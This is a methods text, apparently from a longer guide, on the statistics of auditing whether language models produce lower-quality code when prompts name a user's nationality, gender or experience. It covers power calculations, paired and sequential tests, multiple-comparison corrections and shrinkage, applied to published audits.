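Scores are paired when they come from the same problems, whatever scale they use. Gupta and colleagues used a paired test for correctness but not for maintainability. They argue that pass-or-fail results suit paired analysis, whereas maintainability is a continuous measure, so they treated the programs for each description as an independent sample and used the Mann-Whitney test. The maintainability scores were also paired, so the team could have used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on the differences within each problem.

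The choice of test probably doesn't affect the main conclusion for Gemini. The unpaired test showed a significant decrease for all 18 descriptions, even though it was probably too conservative, since programs for the same problem are likely to have similar maintainability scores.

The size of the decrease is less clear from the paper. According to the abstract, the effects on maintainability and style are negligible, with every Cliff's delta below 0.15. This is correct for style, but the deltas for maintainability range from −0.135 to −0.520. All 18 are below 0.15 because they are negative, but only two are negligible in size by the convention the paper uses. The delta of −0.520 is for a junior woman from Spain, and it means that a random program written for her is less maintainable than a random neutral program about 76% of the time, ignoring ties.

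The choice of an unpaired test matters more for GPT-OSS-120B, where the test found no significant differences. The largest difference was an increase of 1.21 points for a junior man from India, with a standard error of about 0.48 points. If 700 problems had answers under both prompts, and the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would have a standard error of about 0.36 points. The same increase would then be significant even after correction for 18 comparisons, though still small on a 100-point scale. The paper's finding of no difference may therefore be partly due to the unpaired test's lower power. Gupta and colleagues have released their responses and scripts, so another researcher could check this.

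## Calculating the number of tasks and repeats

An auditor can calculate how many tasks an audit needs from the smallest drop that matters and how much outputs vary. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The auditor sets 2.8 standard errors equal to the smallest drop that matters and solves for the number of tasks.

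Every formula below contains the square of that multiplier:

(1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85

The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from 80% power. For 90% power, 0.842 becomes 1.282 and the required sample size grows by about a third. An auditor who corrects for testing many groups replaces 1.960 with a larger number.

### One output per prompt on each task

For an unpaired comparison of pass-or-fail outputs, the formula is:

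n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here n is the number of outputs needed for each prompt, p₁ is the pass rate with the neutral prompt, p₂ is the pass rate with the group named, and d is the drop, p₁ − p₂. A single output with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the square brackets contain the variance of the difference between one output from each prompt. The formula assumes all outputs are independent.

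If both prompts run on the same tasks, the auditor can use the formula for McNemar's test:

n = 7.85 × ψ / d²

In this version, n is the number of tasks, each with one output per prompt, and ψ is the share of discordant pairs. A more exact version subtracts d² from ψ in one place, but this rarely changes n by more than a few per cent.

The table gives the numbers needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level when the pass rate with a neutral prompt is 80%. The paired column assumes that 11% of pairs are discordant, as in the LiveCodeBench audit's comparison for a junior, non-binary developer from India.

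| True drop | Outputs per prompt, unpaired | Outputs per prompt, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 86 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 345 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 2,160 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 8,630 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many outputs, because the standard error must also be halved and it falls only with the square root of the number of outputs. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) describe this growth as exponential in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, but it is quadratic. In most of the cases they examined using human ratings of machine translation, a standard technique for reducing variance helped only about as much as collecting 1.2 times as many ratings, while the comparisons they cared about needed at least twice as many.

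The number of outputs needed for an unpaired comparison also depends on the starting pass rate, because results vary most when passes and failures are equally common. Detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,560 outputs per prompt when the starting pass rate is 50%, but only 430 when it is 95%.

If the number of outputs is already fixed, the auditor can solve the same formulas for the drop:

minimum detectable effect, unpaired = 2.80 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

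minimum detectable effect, paired = 2.80 × √(ψ / n)

In the unpaired version, p₂ depends on the drop the auditor is solving for. The auditor can start with p₂ equal to p₁, calculate the drop, put the new p₂ back into the formula, and repeat until the drop settles.

### How the discordant share changes the answer

The number of paired tasks is proportional to the discordant share. For a 2-point drop from 80%, it changes like this:

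| Discordant pairs | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 980 |
| 11% | 2,160 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 33% | 6,500 |

The last row matches the unpaired figure. If the two prompts' results were independent, about 33% of pairs would be discordant, and pairing would have no benefit.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of calculation to language research and estimated the minimum detectable effect for comparisons between a new model and the best existing one on standard test sets. MRPC and SST-2 are nearly the same size, with 1,725 and 1,821 items, but their minimum detectable effects were 1.62 and 1.02 points. Putting these figures into the paired formula gives discordant shares of about 6% and 2%, which accounts for the difference. Even the smaller effect is larger than the average improvement of 0.57 points reported in papers claiming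 a record on SST-2.

An auditor can estimate the discordant share from a pilot. Card and colleagues found that two models' rate of agreement on one part of a reading test predicted their rate on another part, with a correlation of 0.99. But the shares they measured between different models don't apply to a group audit, because it compares a model with itself.

Software that assumes unpaired data can give the wrong sample size to an auditor planning a paired test. The power function in *evalci* uses the unpaired formula unless the user switches to simulation and specifies how strongly the two sets of results are correlated. The built-in function for proportions in the statistical language R is also unpaired. It gives 1,094 outputs per prompt for a drop from 80% to 75%, which differs slightly from the table because the variance formula is different. An auditor who relied on either unpaired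 calculation could conclude that a 2-point drop needs 6,500 tasks when 2,160 would be enough, and give up on a feasible audit.

### Tasks with repeats

Miller gives a formula that covers repeats and works for graded scores as well as passes and failures:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

The symbols have these meanings in a group audit:

- n is the number of tasks.
- ω² (omega squared) is the task-by-group variation.
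- σ_A² and σ_B² are the sampling variances under the neutral prompt and the group prompt.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of repeats per task for each prompt.
- δ (delta) is the drop to be detected.

The inverse gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / n)

Miller uses the first formula to suggest that new tests of AI models should have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with no sampling variance takes 969 questions. With the correct variance of 1/12 instead of his 1/9, the number falls to 727. Neither number is a good rule for group audits, where ω² is likely to be much smaller because both prompts go to the same model.

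In the made-up pilot, the task-by-group variation was 0.010 and the sampling variance was 0.060 for each prompt. To detect a 3-point drop, the auditor would need:

| Repeats per prompt | Tasks | Outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,134 | 1,134 |
| 2 | 611 | 1,222 |
| 5 | 297 | 1,485 |
| 10 | 192 | 1,920 |

The auditor always needs the fewest outputs in total when generating one output per task. Repeats greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, which helps if good tasks are hard to write. With five repeats, the auditor needs about a quarter as many tasks but 31% more outputs than with one output per task.

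### More tasks or more repeats

Adding repeats helps only up to a point, which is easiest to see when outputs are noisier. Suppose the sampling variance is 1/6 for each prompt, as in Miller's example, and the task-by-group variation is again 0.01.

| Tasks | Repeats per prompt | Outputs per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 11.0 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 5.1 points |
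| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 3.5 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 3.3 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.0 points |

With ten times as many outputs, the auditor can detect a drop of 5.1 points by adding repeats or 3.5 points by adding tasks. With only 50 tasks, no number of repeats will bring the smallest detectable drop below 4.0 points, because 2.80 × √(0.01 / 50) = 0.040. Going from five repeats on 500 tasks to one output on each of 2,500 tasks reduces the smallest detectable drop very little.

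The best number of repeats depends on what a new task costs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived a formula for the score of a single model. Adapted to the difference between two prompts, it becomes:

best number of repeats = √((sampling variance × cost of a task) / (task-by-group variation × cost of an output))

If writing and checking a task costs as much as producing and grading ten outputs, the pilot's variances give an optimum of √(0.06 × 10 / 0.01), or about 8 repeats per task. Anything from 4 to 15 repeats would cost at most about 11% more for the same power. This tolerance helps because the pilot's estimate of task-by-group variation was very uncertain.

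Repeats can help more in a paired group audit than in measuring a single score. Zhou and colleagues were more pessimistic about repeats because they studied single scores. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 23%. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Differences in difficulty between problems count as noise in a single score, but they cancel in a paired audit. With the pilot's variances, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around the drop by 72%.

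### Noise that more tasks cannot remove

Miller's formula treats tasks as independent, which they often aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. Across random draws of a 100-problem test, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. Coding tasks from the same software project were less alike than problems from the same template. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

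To allow for this, an auditor can multiply the number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of tasks in each cluster. In a group audit, ρ should be the correlation between the measured drops on tasks in the same cluster, not between their scores. CrowdStrike's 50 tasks covered 10 areas of security, or about five tasks per area. If drops in the same area had a correlation of 0.1, a similar audit would need 40% more tasks.

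With very few clusters, the audit's own data can't show how much the clusters differ. For tests with two projects, Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling the projects, and the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Intervals based on the correlation in other systems' earlier results contained it about 95% of the time. An auditor with very few clusters should therefore take ρ from a pilot or earlier audit with more clusters.

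Adding tasks also can't reduce the noise from a wording that all the tasks share. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to measure AI capabilities, recommends writing at least three phrasings of each question and using the rest of the budget for more questions instead of repeats of each phrasing. A group audit could similarly spread its repeats over several sentences that name the group.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that more tasks can't remove a model grader's consistent preference for one system, although more graders can reduce it. The paper's "minimum detectable difference" is only 1.96 standard errors, so an auditor who uses its formula should increase the result by 43% to get 80% power.

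### Claims about these tasks or about all tasks

The 4-point limit for 50 tasks applies only if the auditor wants to generalise to other tasks. For a claim about those 50 tasks alone, ω² drops out of Miller's formula, leaving only the sampling variance:

minimum detectable effect for fixed tasks = 2.80 × √(2σ² / (n × K))

With a sampling variance of 1/6, 50 tasks with 50 repeats each can then detect a drop of 3.2 points instead of 5.1. With 500 repeats each, they can detect a drop of 1.0 point, and more repeats keep reducing the smallest detectable drop toward zero.

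A company that sends the same 50 requests to a model every day may want a result about only those requests. A researcher who only wants to show that naming a group can affect quality at all may also want this, since a real drop on 50 fixed tasks is enough to prove it. But a regulator who asks whether people in Tibet get worse code needs a result that applies to the requests those people make, which requires the larger standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* takes the view that most people who test AI models care about the underlying ability and not the specific questions.

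Pooling all the outputs and treating them as independent can give the wrong answer to both questions. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the pooled interval for a model's score was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. To make the claim about fixed tasks, an auditor also needs at least two repeats per prompt, because a single output can't show how much a task's results vary.

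### What 250 outputs could detect

Each of CrowdStrike's configurations had 250 outputs. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 outputs, the unpaired formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 10.7 points, so the 8.2-point rise for an industrial control system in Tibet was smaller than the test could reliably detect. A repeat of the test would detect a true rise of 8.2 points about 59% of the time. The minimum detectable effect would fall to about 8 points if the baseline came from many thousands of outputs.

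The comparison that isolates Tibet, a rise from 22.8% to 27.2%, is weaker. An unpaired test with 250 outputs per side would detect a true rise of 4.4 points only about 21% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,500 outputs per side. A measured rise would have to be at least 7.6 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true rise by a factor of at least 1.7.

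A paired analysis might detect smaller drops. With the made-up pilot's variances, 50 tasks with five repeats could detect a drop of 7.3 points. CrowdStrike's tasks may be more or less noisy, and nobody outside the company can check without the results for each task.

The failed replication by gersonkroiz was much less sensitive. With 100 outputs per phrase and a baseline of 19%, an unpaired test could reliably detect only rises of at least 17 points, about twice what CrowdStrike reported. The replication was therefore likely to find no difference even if the original result was correct, and its grader made that even more likely.

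CrowdStrike's study had limited power because it divided its 30,250 outputs per model among 121 configurations. The same number of outputs would cover 550 tasks with five repeats under each of 11 prompts, one of them neutral. With the pilot's variances, each of the ten comparisons with the neutral prompt could detect a change of 2.2 points. CrowdStrike's design suits a broad search for phrases that might matter, while the narrower design would give much more precise estimates for the phrases it included.

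### Calculating power by simulation

The formulas rely on a normal curve and a simple design. They can be misleading if discordant pairs are rare, if scores bunch at one end of a scale, or if several wordings and clusters overlap. In these cases, the auditor can simulate the audit many times on a computer and count how often it finds the drop. The version below follows the general method of Card and colleagues, adapted to pass-or-fail tasks with repeats:

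```
choose the number of tasks n, repeats K and average drop d
detected = 0
repeat 2,000 times:
    for each of the n tasks:
        p = chance of passing, drawn from the spread in the pilot
        g = drop on this task, drawn around d with the
            task-by-group variation from the pilot
        neutral = number of passes in K tries with chance p
        group   = number of passes in K tries with chance p - g
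                  (kept between 0 and 1)
        difference = (neutral - group) / K
    run the planned test on the n differences
    if p-value < 0.05 and average difference > 0:
        detected = detected + 1
power = detected / 2,000
```

The auditor raises n until the power reaches 80%. With 2,000 simulated audits, the estimate of power is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The auditor should also run the program with d set to zero. The test should then declare a drop in about 2.5% of simulated audits, and a much higher figure means that the test gives too many false alarms. Keeping the chances between 0 and 1 can shrink the average drop, because a task the model nearly always fails has little room to get worse. The program should therefore also report the average drop it actually used.

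The 86 pairs in the table above would contain only nine or ten discordant pairs on average, too few to trust the normal approximation, so the formula's answer needs checking. Calculating power from all the possible outcomes gives about 90% for McNemar's test without a correction and about 80% for the exact version. The formula's answer is therefore large enough for either version in this case.

Simulation is also useful when the drop may vary across tasks. A 2-point average drop could mean that one task in ten gets 20 points worse, which gives a task-by-group variation of 0.0036, or that one task in 50 goes from always passing to always failing, which gives 0.0196. With 500 tasks, five repeats and the pilot's sampling variance, the minimum detectable effect is 2.1 points in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

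### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

All these calculations assume that the auditor fixes the size of the audit in advance and tests once at the end. Checking the p-value as results come in, and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05, makes false alarms more likely. The p-value fluctuates as data accumulate, even if naming the group has no effect, so each check is another chance for it to be below 0.05. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%, and with 20 it is about 25%.

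Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 separate comparisons, which would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Twenty looks at one audit would do so less often, because each look includes all the data from the previous ones. Still, no number of unplanned looks is safe. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks continuously and never stops is certain to get a significant result eventually.

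### Planned looks

A group-sequential test lets the auditor check the results a few times, at points planned in advance, with a stricter threshold at each check than a single test would use. For three evenly spaced checks, one common version (the Pocock correction) uses a p-value threshold of 0.0221 at each, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

To keep 80% power with the stricter threshold, the auditor must be prepared to collect about 17% more outputs than in an audit with one test at the end. If the true drop is exactly the size the auditor planned for, early stopping means the audit uses about 18% fewer outputs on average than the single-test audit. If there is no drop, the audit usually runs to the end and uses about 14% more.

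Wei and colleagues avoided some of that waste by also stopping if the p-value at any look was above 0.5, which they treated as hopeless. In their simulations on 4,004 comparisons between translation systems, stopping early with about 990 human ratings per comparison gave the same average power as a fixed design with 1,200.

The rule for hopeless results suits a company that compares many systems and doesn't mind missing small differences. It is a poor fit for an audit that may need to show that a model treats a group equally well, because that claim requires a precise estimate and stopping early makes the estimate less precise. Stopping early for a significant drop also tends to make the estimated drop too large, because an audit is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the drop.

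### Tests based on betting

A betting test lets the auditor check the results after every task and stop at any time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents one for checking whether a model treats two groups of people differently. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new result before seeing it. The bets are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the model treats both groups alike. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, whatever the betting strategy. The auditor can therefore declare a difference as soon as the gambler has $20.

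For paired tasks, the rule after each task is:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (neutral score − group score))

The stake λ (lambda) is the share of the money at risk, and scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the gambler always stakes 0.2 on a drop. A task that passes only with the neutral prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.2, a task that passes only with the group prompt multiplies it by 0.8, and all other tasks leave it unchanged. In the LiveCodeBench audit's comparison for a junior, non-binary developer from India, those counts were 78 and 40:

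1.2⁷⁸ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 200

The gambler ends with about $200, well above the threshold. If the true drop were as large as the measured one, the wealth would pass $20 after about 600 of the 1,055 problems on average. The evidence is weaker than McNemar's test suggests, though. A wealth of $200 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/200, or 0.005, compared with 0.0005 for McNemar's test, which is the price of being allowed to stop at any time. (Neither figure accounts for the other 17 descriptions.)

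The method by Chugg and colleagues adjusts the stake after each result, so the auditor doesn't need to guess it. The expected number of observations grows slightly faster than 1/d², so small drops still take many observations to detect. Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests on data about loans, income and insurance. When they left the threshold at the usual level, the permutation tests occasionally stopped sooner than betting, but their false alarm rate was above 50%. When they halved the threshold with each new look at the data, the permutation tests were usually slower than betting.

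The same approach can be used to ignore differences too small to matter. If the margin (the smallest effect of interest) is 2 points, the gambler bets only on drops larger than that. This takes more observations, because the number needed depends on how far the true drop exceeds the margin. To detect a 4-point drop with a 2-point margin, the auditor needs at least four times as many observations as with no margin.

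As with the paired t-test, an auditor with repeated outputs should average the repeats for each prompt first, then place one bet per task.

For a one-off audit with automatic grading, a fixed number of tasks is simpler and gives a cleaner estimate. Planned looks make more sense when people grade the outputs, because each output they don't have to grade saves money. Betting is most useful for monitoring a model after release, when the developer may update it and nobody knows how long the audit will last. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a betting test to detect changes in a language model's behaviour.

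None of these methods lets the auditor choose new tasks based on earlier results and still report an average drop. If an auditor sees a drop on cryptography tasks and then adds more of them, the average will reflect that choice. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues developed betting tests for this kind of search, but those tests check whether performance falls below a chosen level for some sizeable subset of requests. The tests sometimes needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion. They could quickly reveal a serious failure in one kind of task, but they would not show how much worse the model's work is on average when a prompt names the group.

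## Testing many groups against one baseline

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, much as checking one result many times does. If an auditor runs 18 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the groups affects quality, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, where the family is the whole set of tests. Gupta and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why they corrected the p-values for their 18 user descriptions.

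The 60% figure is too high for their design because all 18 tests share one neutral run. If all the noise is sampling variance, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 40%. The expected number of false alarms is still 0.9, so an audit of this kind that has any false alarms has more than two on average.

### Four corrections, step by step

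The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 18 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/18 = 0.0028 to count as significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and finds at least as many real drops. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. For example, the reanalysis of nine models in *evalci* used Holm's method to correct for all 36 pairs of models. Three gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The other 33 had already passed, so Holm's method multiplied the smallest of the three remaining p-values by only 3. Bonferroni would have multiplied it by 36, giving about 0.8.

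The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 1/18 of 5%, the second with 2/18 of 5%, and so on up to the full 5%.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold. Declare that result and all those before it significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

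Dunnett's test compares several groups with one baseline. It accounts for the correlation that the shared baseline creates between the comparisons, so its cut-off is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. For 18 groups that each have as many outputs as the baseline, the cut-off is 2.88 standard errors (a p-value of about 0.004) instead of 2.99. The standard version assumes roughly normal estimates with equal variances.

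The table applies the first three methods to the eight p-values below 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness:

| Description | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, non-binary, India | 0.0007 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Junior, non-binary, Brazil | 0.0112 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 | 0.0056 |
| Junior man, Brazil | 0.0172 | 0.0028 | 0.0031 | 0.0083 |
| Junior woman, Brazil | 0.0191 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 | 0.0111 |
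| Junior woman, India | 0.0302 | 0.0028 | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |
| Senior man, Brazil | 0.0437 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0167 |
| Junior woman, Spain | 0.0455 | 0.0028 | 0.0042 | 0.0194 |
| Junior man, Spain | 0.0466 | 0.0028 | 0.0045 | 0.0222 |

Only the first description survives, whichever method the auditor uses. It also passes Dunnett's test, and the second doesn't.

If the team had accepted a false discovery rate of 10%, all the thresholds in the last column would double, and the first four descriptions would count as significant. The second and third would still narrowly miss their own thresholds, but they would count because the fourth meets its own. An auditor therefore has to choose the rate before seeing the results.

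### An accusation or a screen

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when certifying that a model performs adequately for certain groups, because a false certificate could hide real harm. But they recommend controlling the false discovery rate when flagging groups that may have a problem, because they consider a false flag less serious. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method for flagging.

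Cherian and Candès tried this on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was more than 5 percentage points above average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. A few of those flags could be wrong without changing the conclusion that the program makes more of these errors for young people.

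If an audit flags 20 groups at a false discovery rate of 5%, about one of the flags may be false, and nobody knows which. That is acceptable for a list of groups to investigate further, but a false flag is serious when it becomes a public accusation, such as a headline saying that a company's model writes worse code for Tibet. For a claim about one group, the auditor should use Holm's method or Dunnett's test.

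Strong protection against false accusations means missing many real cases. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, estimated that 17% of employers in one experiment discriminated by race. Sending ten fictitious applications to each job would identify 7% to 10% of the discriminators and falsely accuse fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, this would correctly accuse 12 to 17 and falsely accuse at most two, but it would miss more than 150 discriminators.

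### What correction costs

A stricter threshold raises the minimum detectable effect. For the largest drop in the LiveCodeBench audit, the standard error was 1.02 points. The minimum detectable effect was therefore 2.9 points for a single test, but it is higher after the Bonferroni correction:

(2.991 + 0.842) × 1.02 = 3.9 points

To detect a 2.9-point drop, an auditor who corrects for testing 18 groups needs about 1.9 times as many trials per group as one who makes no correction. With 120 groups, the multiplier is about 2.4. The multiplier grows slowly, but it applies to every group, so the total number of trials grows much faster.

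Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report this loss of power in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer a 68-question survey as those people. They then changed each person's gender, job role or education. With 100 profiles, a single test could detect a shift of 0.28 standard deviations with 80% power. After correction for multiple tests, the smallest detectable shift was 0.50. The education change had an average effect of 0.59, large enough to detect. The gender change averaged only 0.12, and they acknowledge that the study was too small to confirm it in individual tests. Detecting an effect of 0.12 would take about 550 profiles in a single test and about 1,700 after their correction.

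The correction reduced power this much because it covered so many tests. The study changed three characteristics and scored 12 parts of the survey, which makes 36 tests per model. Correcting for only those 36 would give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.40. The study's threshold corresponds to about 1,560 tests, so it covers all the models together. That is appropriate for searching all 37 models for any effect, but stricter than necessary for someone who uses only one.

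The choice of family can also determine whether a result is significant. Gupta and colleagues corrected for the 18 descriptions separately for each measure of quality. With a Bonferroni correction covering four measures, the threshold would be 0.05/72 = 0.00069, and the p-value of 0.00066 for the junior, non-binary developer from India would be just below it. If the family also included both models, the threshold would fall to 0.00035 and the result would no longer be significant. None of these families is the only correct one. The auditor should choose the family in advance, based on the claim the audit is meant to support, and include every test that could have led to that claim.

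### Noise in the shared baseline

Gemini's 18 drops out of 18 are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 18 comparisons use the same neutral run, and correcting the p-values does not remove the noise in that run. If the descriptions made no difference, each of the 19 runs would be equally likely to have the highest pass rate, so the chance that the neutral run came first would be 1 in 19, or about 5%. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, the chance of 18 drops would be 1 in 262,144.

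The published results give a rough estimate of the noise. On average, the neutral prompt and a description had different results on about 113 of the 1,055 problems. If all those differences came from sampling, the neutral run's pass rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The standard error is lower if some of them reflect real effects on particular problems.

Averaging the 18 drops does little to reduce the uncertainty, because they all share the error in the baseline score. The average drop is 1.66 points, with a standard error of 0.73 points and a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 3.1 points. This is moderate evidence that describing the user made Gemini less accurate on these problems (p ≈ 0.02). Treating the 18 drops as independent would give a standard error of only 0.24 points and make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

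The remedy is to run the neutral prompt more often than each group prompt. With K₀ neutral outputs and K group outputs per task, the sampling variance of each difference is proportional to:

1/K₀ + 1/K

For a fixed total number of outputs, the standard error of each group's difference from the baseline is smallest when the number of neutral outputs is √k times the number of outputs per group, where k is the number of groups. That ratio is about 4 for 18 groups and about 11 for 120.

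Three more neutral runs would have made the LiveCodeBench audit only 16% larger. If all the noise came from sampling, they would have lowered the minimum detectable effect after the Bonferroni correction from 3.9 points to about 3.1.

More neutral runs can't correct for the effect of the extra words in each description. An auditor can reduce this problem, and avoid the baseline noise, by comparing groups directly. For example, the difference between the descriptions from Brazil and Spain doesn't depend on the neutral run.

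### Why the gap between groups looks too large

Direct comparisons between groups almost always exaggerate the gap between the best and worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity, including this gap, are too high on average because they count noise as disparity. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups, even when the model was equally accurate for all of them. The same problem made countries look more unequal than genders in the audit by Eren and colleagues.

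In the LiveCodeBench audit, the highest and lowest pass rates among the 18 descriptions are 3.4 points apart. If all 18 had the same true pass rate, this gap would still average about 2.6 points from sampling alone.

Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the spread with the variance instead, because it has a simple correction:

true variance between groups = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error

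The variance across the 18 descriptions is 0.79 squared points, of which about 0.51 is due to sampling. The remaining 0.28 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

A bootstrap interval for the variance between groups needs a second correction, because the bootstrap adds another layer of sampling noise that the auditor must also subtract. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups 1,000 times. Intervals with only the first correction never included the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections included it more than 99% of the time. In a real income dataset, a model's rate of correctly identifying high earners appeared to differ significantly by race and by age, but neither difference was significant after both corrections.

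### Overall tests and planned contrasts

An overall test checks whether the groups differ from each other, without identifying which ones do. Gupta and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test for this on maintainability before comparing individual descriptions with the neutral prompt. A rough overall test for correctness, based on the published pass rates, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the spread among the 18 descriptions, so the spread could be mostly noise. An overall test avoids the multiple-testing problem because it is a single test, but it can easily miss one affected group among many unaffected ones.

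A planned contrast combines groups that share a feature and compares the averages. Each of the 18 descriptions combines a level of experience, a nationality and a gender, so every average below comes from six or nine runs:

| Feature | Average drop from the neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| Junior | 2.20 points |
| Senior | 1.13 points |
| Brazil | 2.02 points |
| India | 1.74 points |
| Spain | 1.23 points |
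| Non-binary | 1.85 points |
| Woman | 1.63 points |
| Man | 1.52 points |

The clearest difference is between junior and senior developers, at 1.07 points, or about 3.2 standard errors if all the noise comes from sampling. It would remain significant after correcting for all seven contrasts (one for experience, three for nationality and three for gender). The gap between Brazil and Spain is about 1.9 standard errors, and the gap between non-binary developers and men is 0.8.

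The one description that remained significant after correction mentions India, a non-binary gender and junior experience. The averages suggest that the word "junior" matters more than the other two details, though a headline would probably focus on those. A model might reasonably write simpler code for a beginner, but that wouldn't excuse code that fails the tests.

The evidence for an effect of experience is still tentative. If the effect of "junior" varied across problems as much as group effects did in the made-up pilot, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors and would not be significant after the correction. The contrast was also chosen after looking at the published results. The data for each problem would allow a proper test.

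Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment that sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average. But after subtracting noise, the gap between men's and women's response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools groups should therefore also check how much the effect differs between them.

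### Shrinking noisy estimates

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups together. It assumes that their true drops come from a common distribution, estimates its average and spread, and moves each group's estimate towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In its simplest form:

shrunken drop = average drop + w × (measured drop − average drop)

The weight w is the true variance between groups divided by the total variance of the measured drops. For the 18 descriptions, it is 0.28/0.79, or about 0.35. The largest drop therefore shrinks from 3.60 points to about 2.3, and the smallest grows from 0.19 points to about 1.1. The 2.3-point estimate is a better guide for planning a follow-up, because the largest of 18 estimates is probably inflated by chance. Shrinkage does not remove the noise from the shared neutral run, because that noise also shifts the average.

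The employer study applied this approach to more data. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the true gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and at least 22 of these identifications should be correct. They identified only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. One reason is that fewer companies seemed to discriminate by gender, so the same evidence against any one company was less convincing.

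*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) sorts 97 companies into four grades because even about 1,000 applications per company were too few to rank them precisely. For a single pair, the method places one company below the other only if that order is at least 80% likely to be correct. This threshold is right if a wrong order is four times as bad as a correct one is good. About 5% of all pairs would be in the wrong order, but the correlation between the grades and the true ranking was only 0.32. An auditor with 250 outputs per group should not publish a ranking of nationalities.

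Shrinkage also depends on a distribution that the auditor has to estimate. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) reanalysed the employer data with a rule that selects companies whose shrunken gap is large enough to justify an investigation. The rule selected 35 companies, but only 17 could be included with confidence.

### CrowdStrike's 121 configurations

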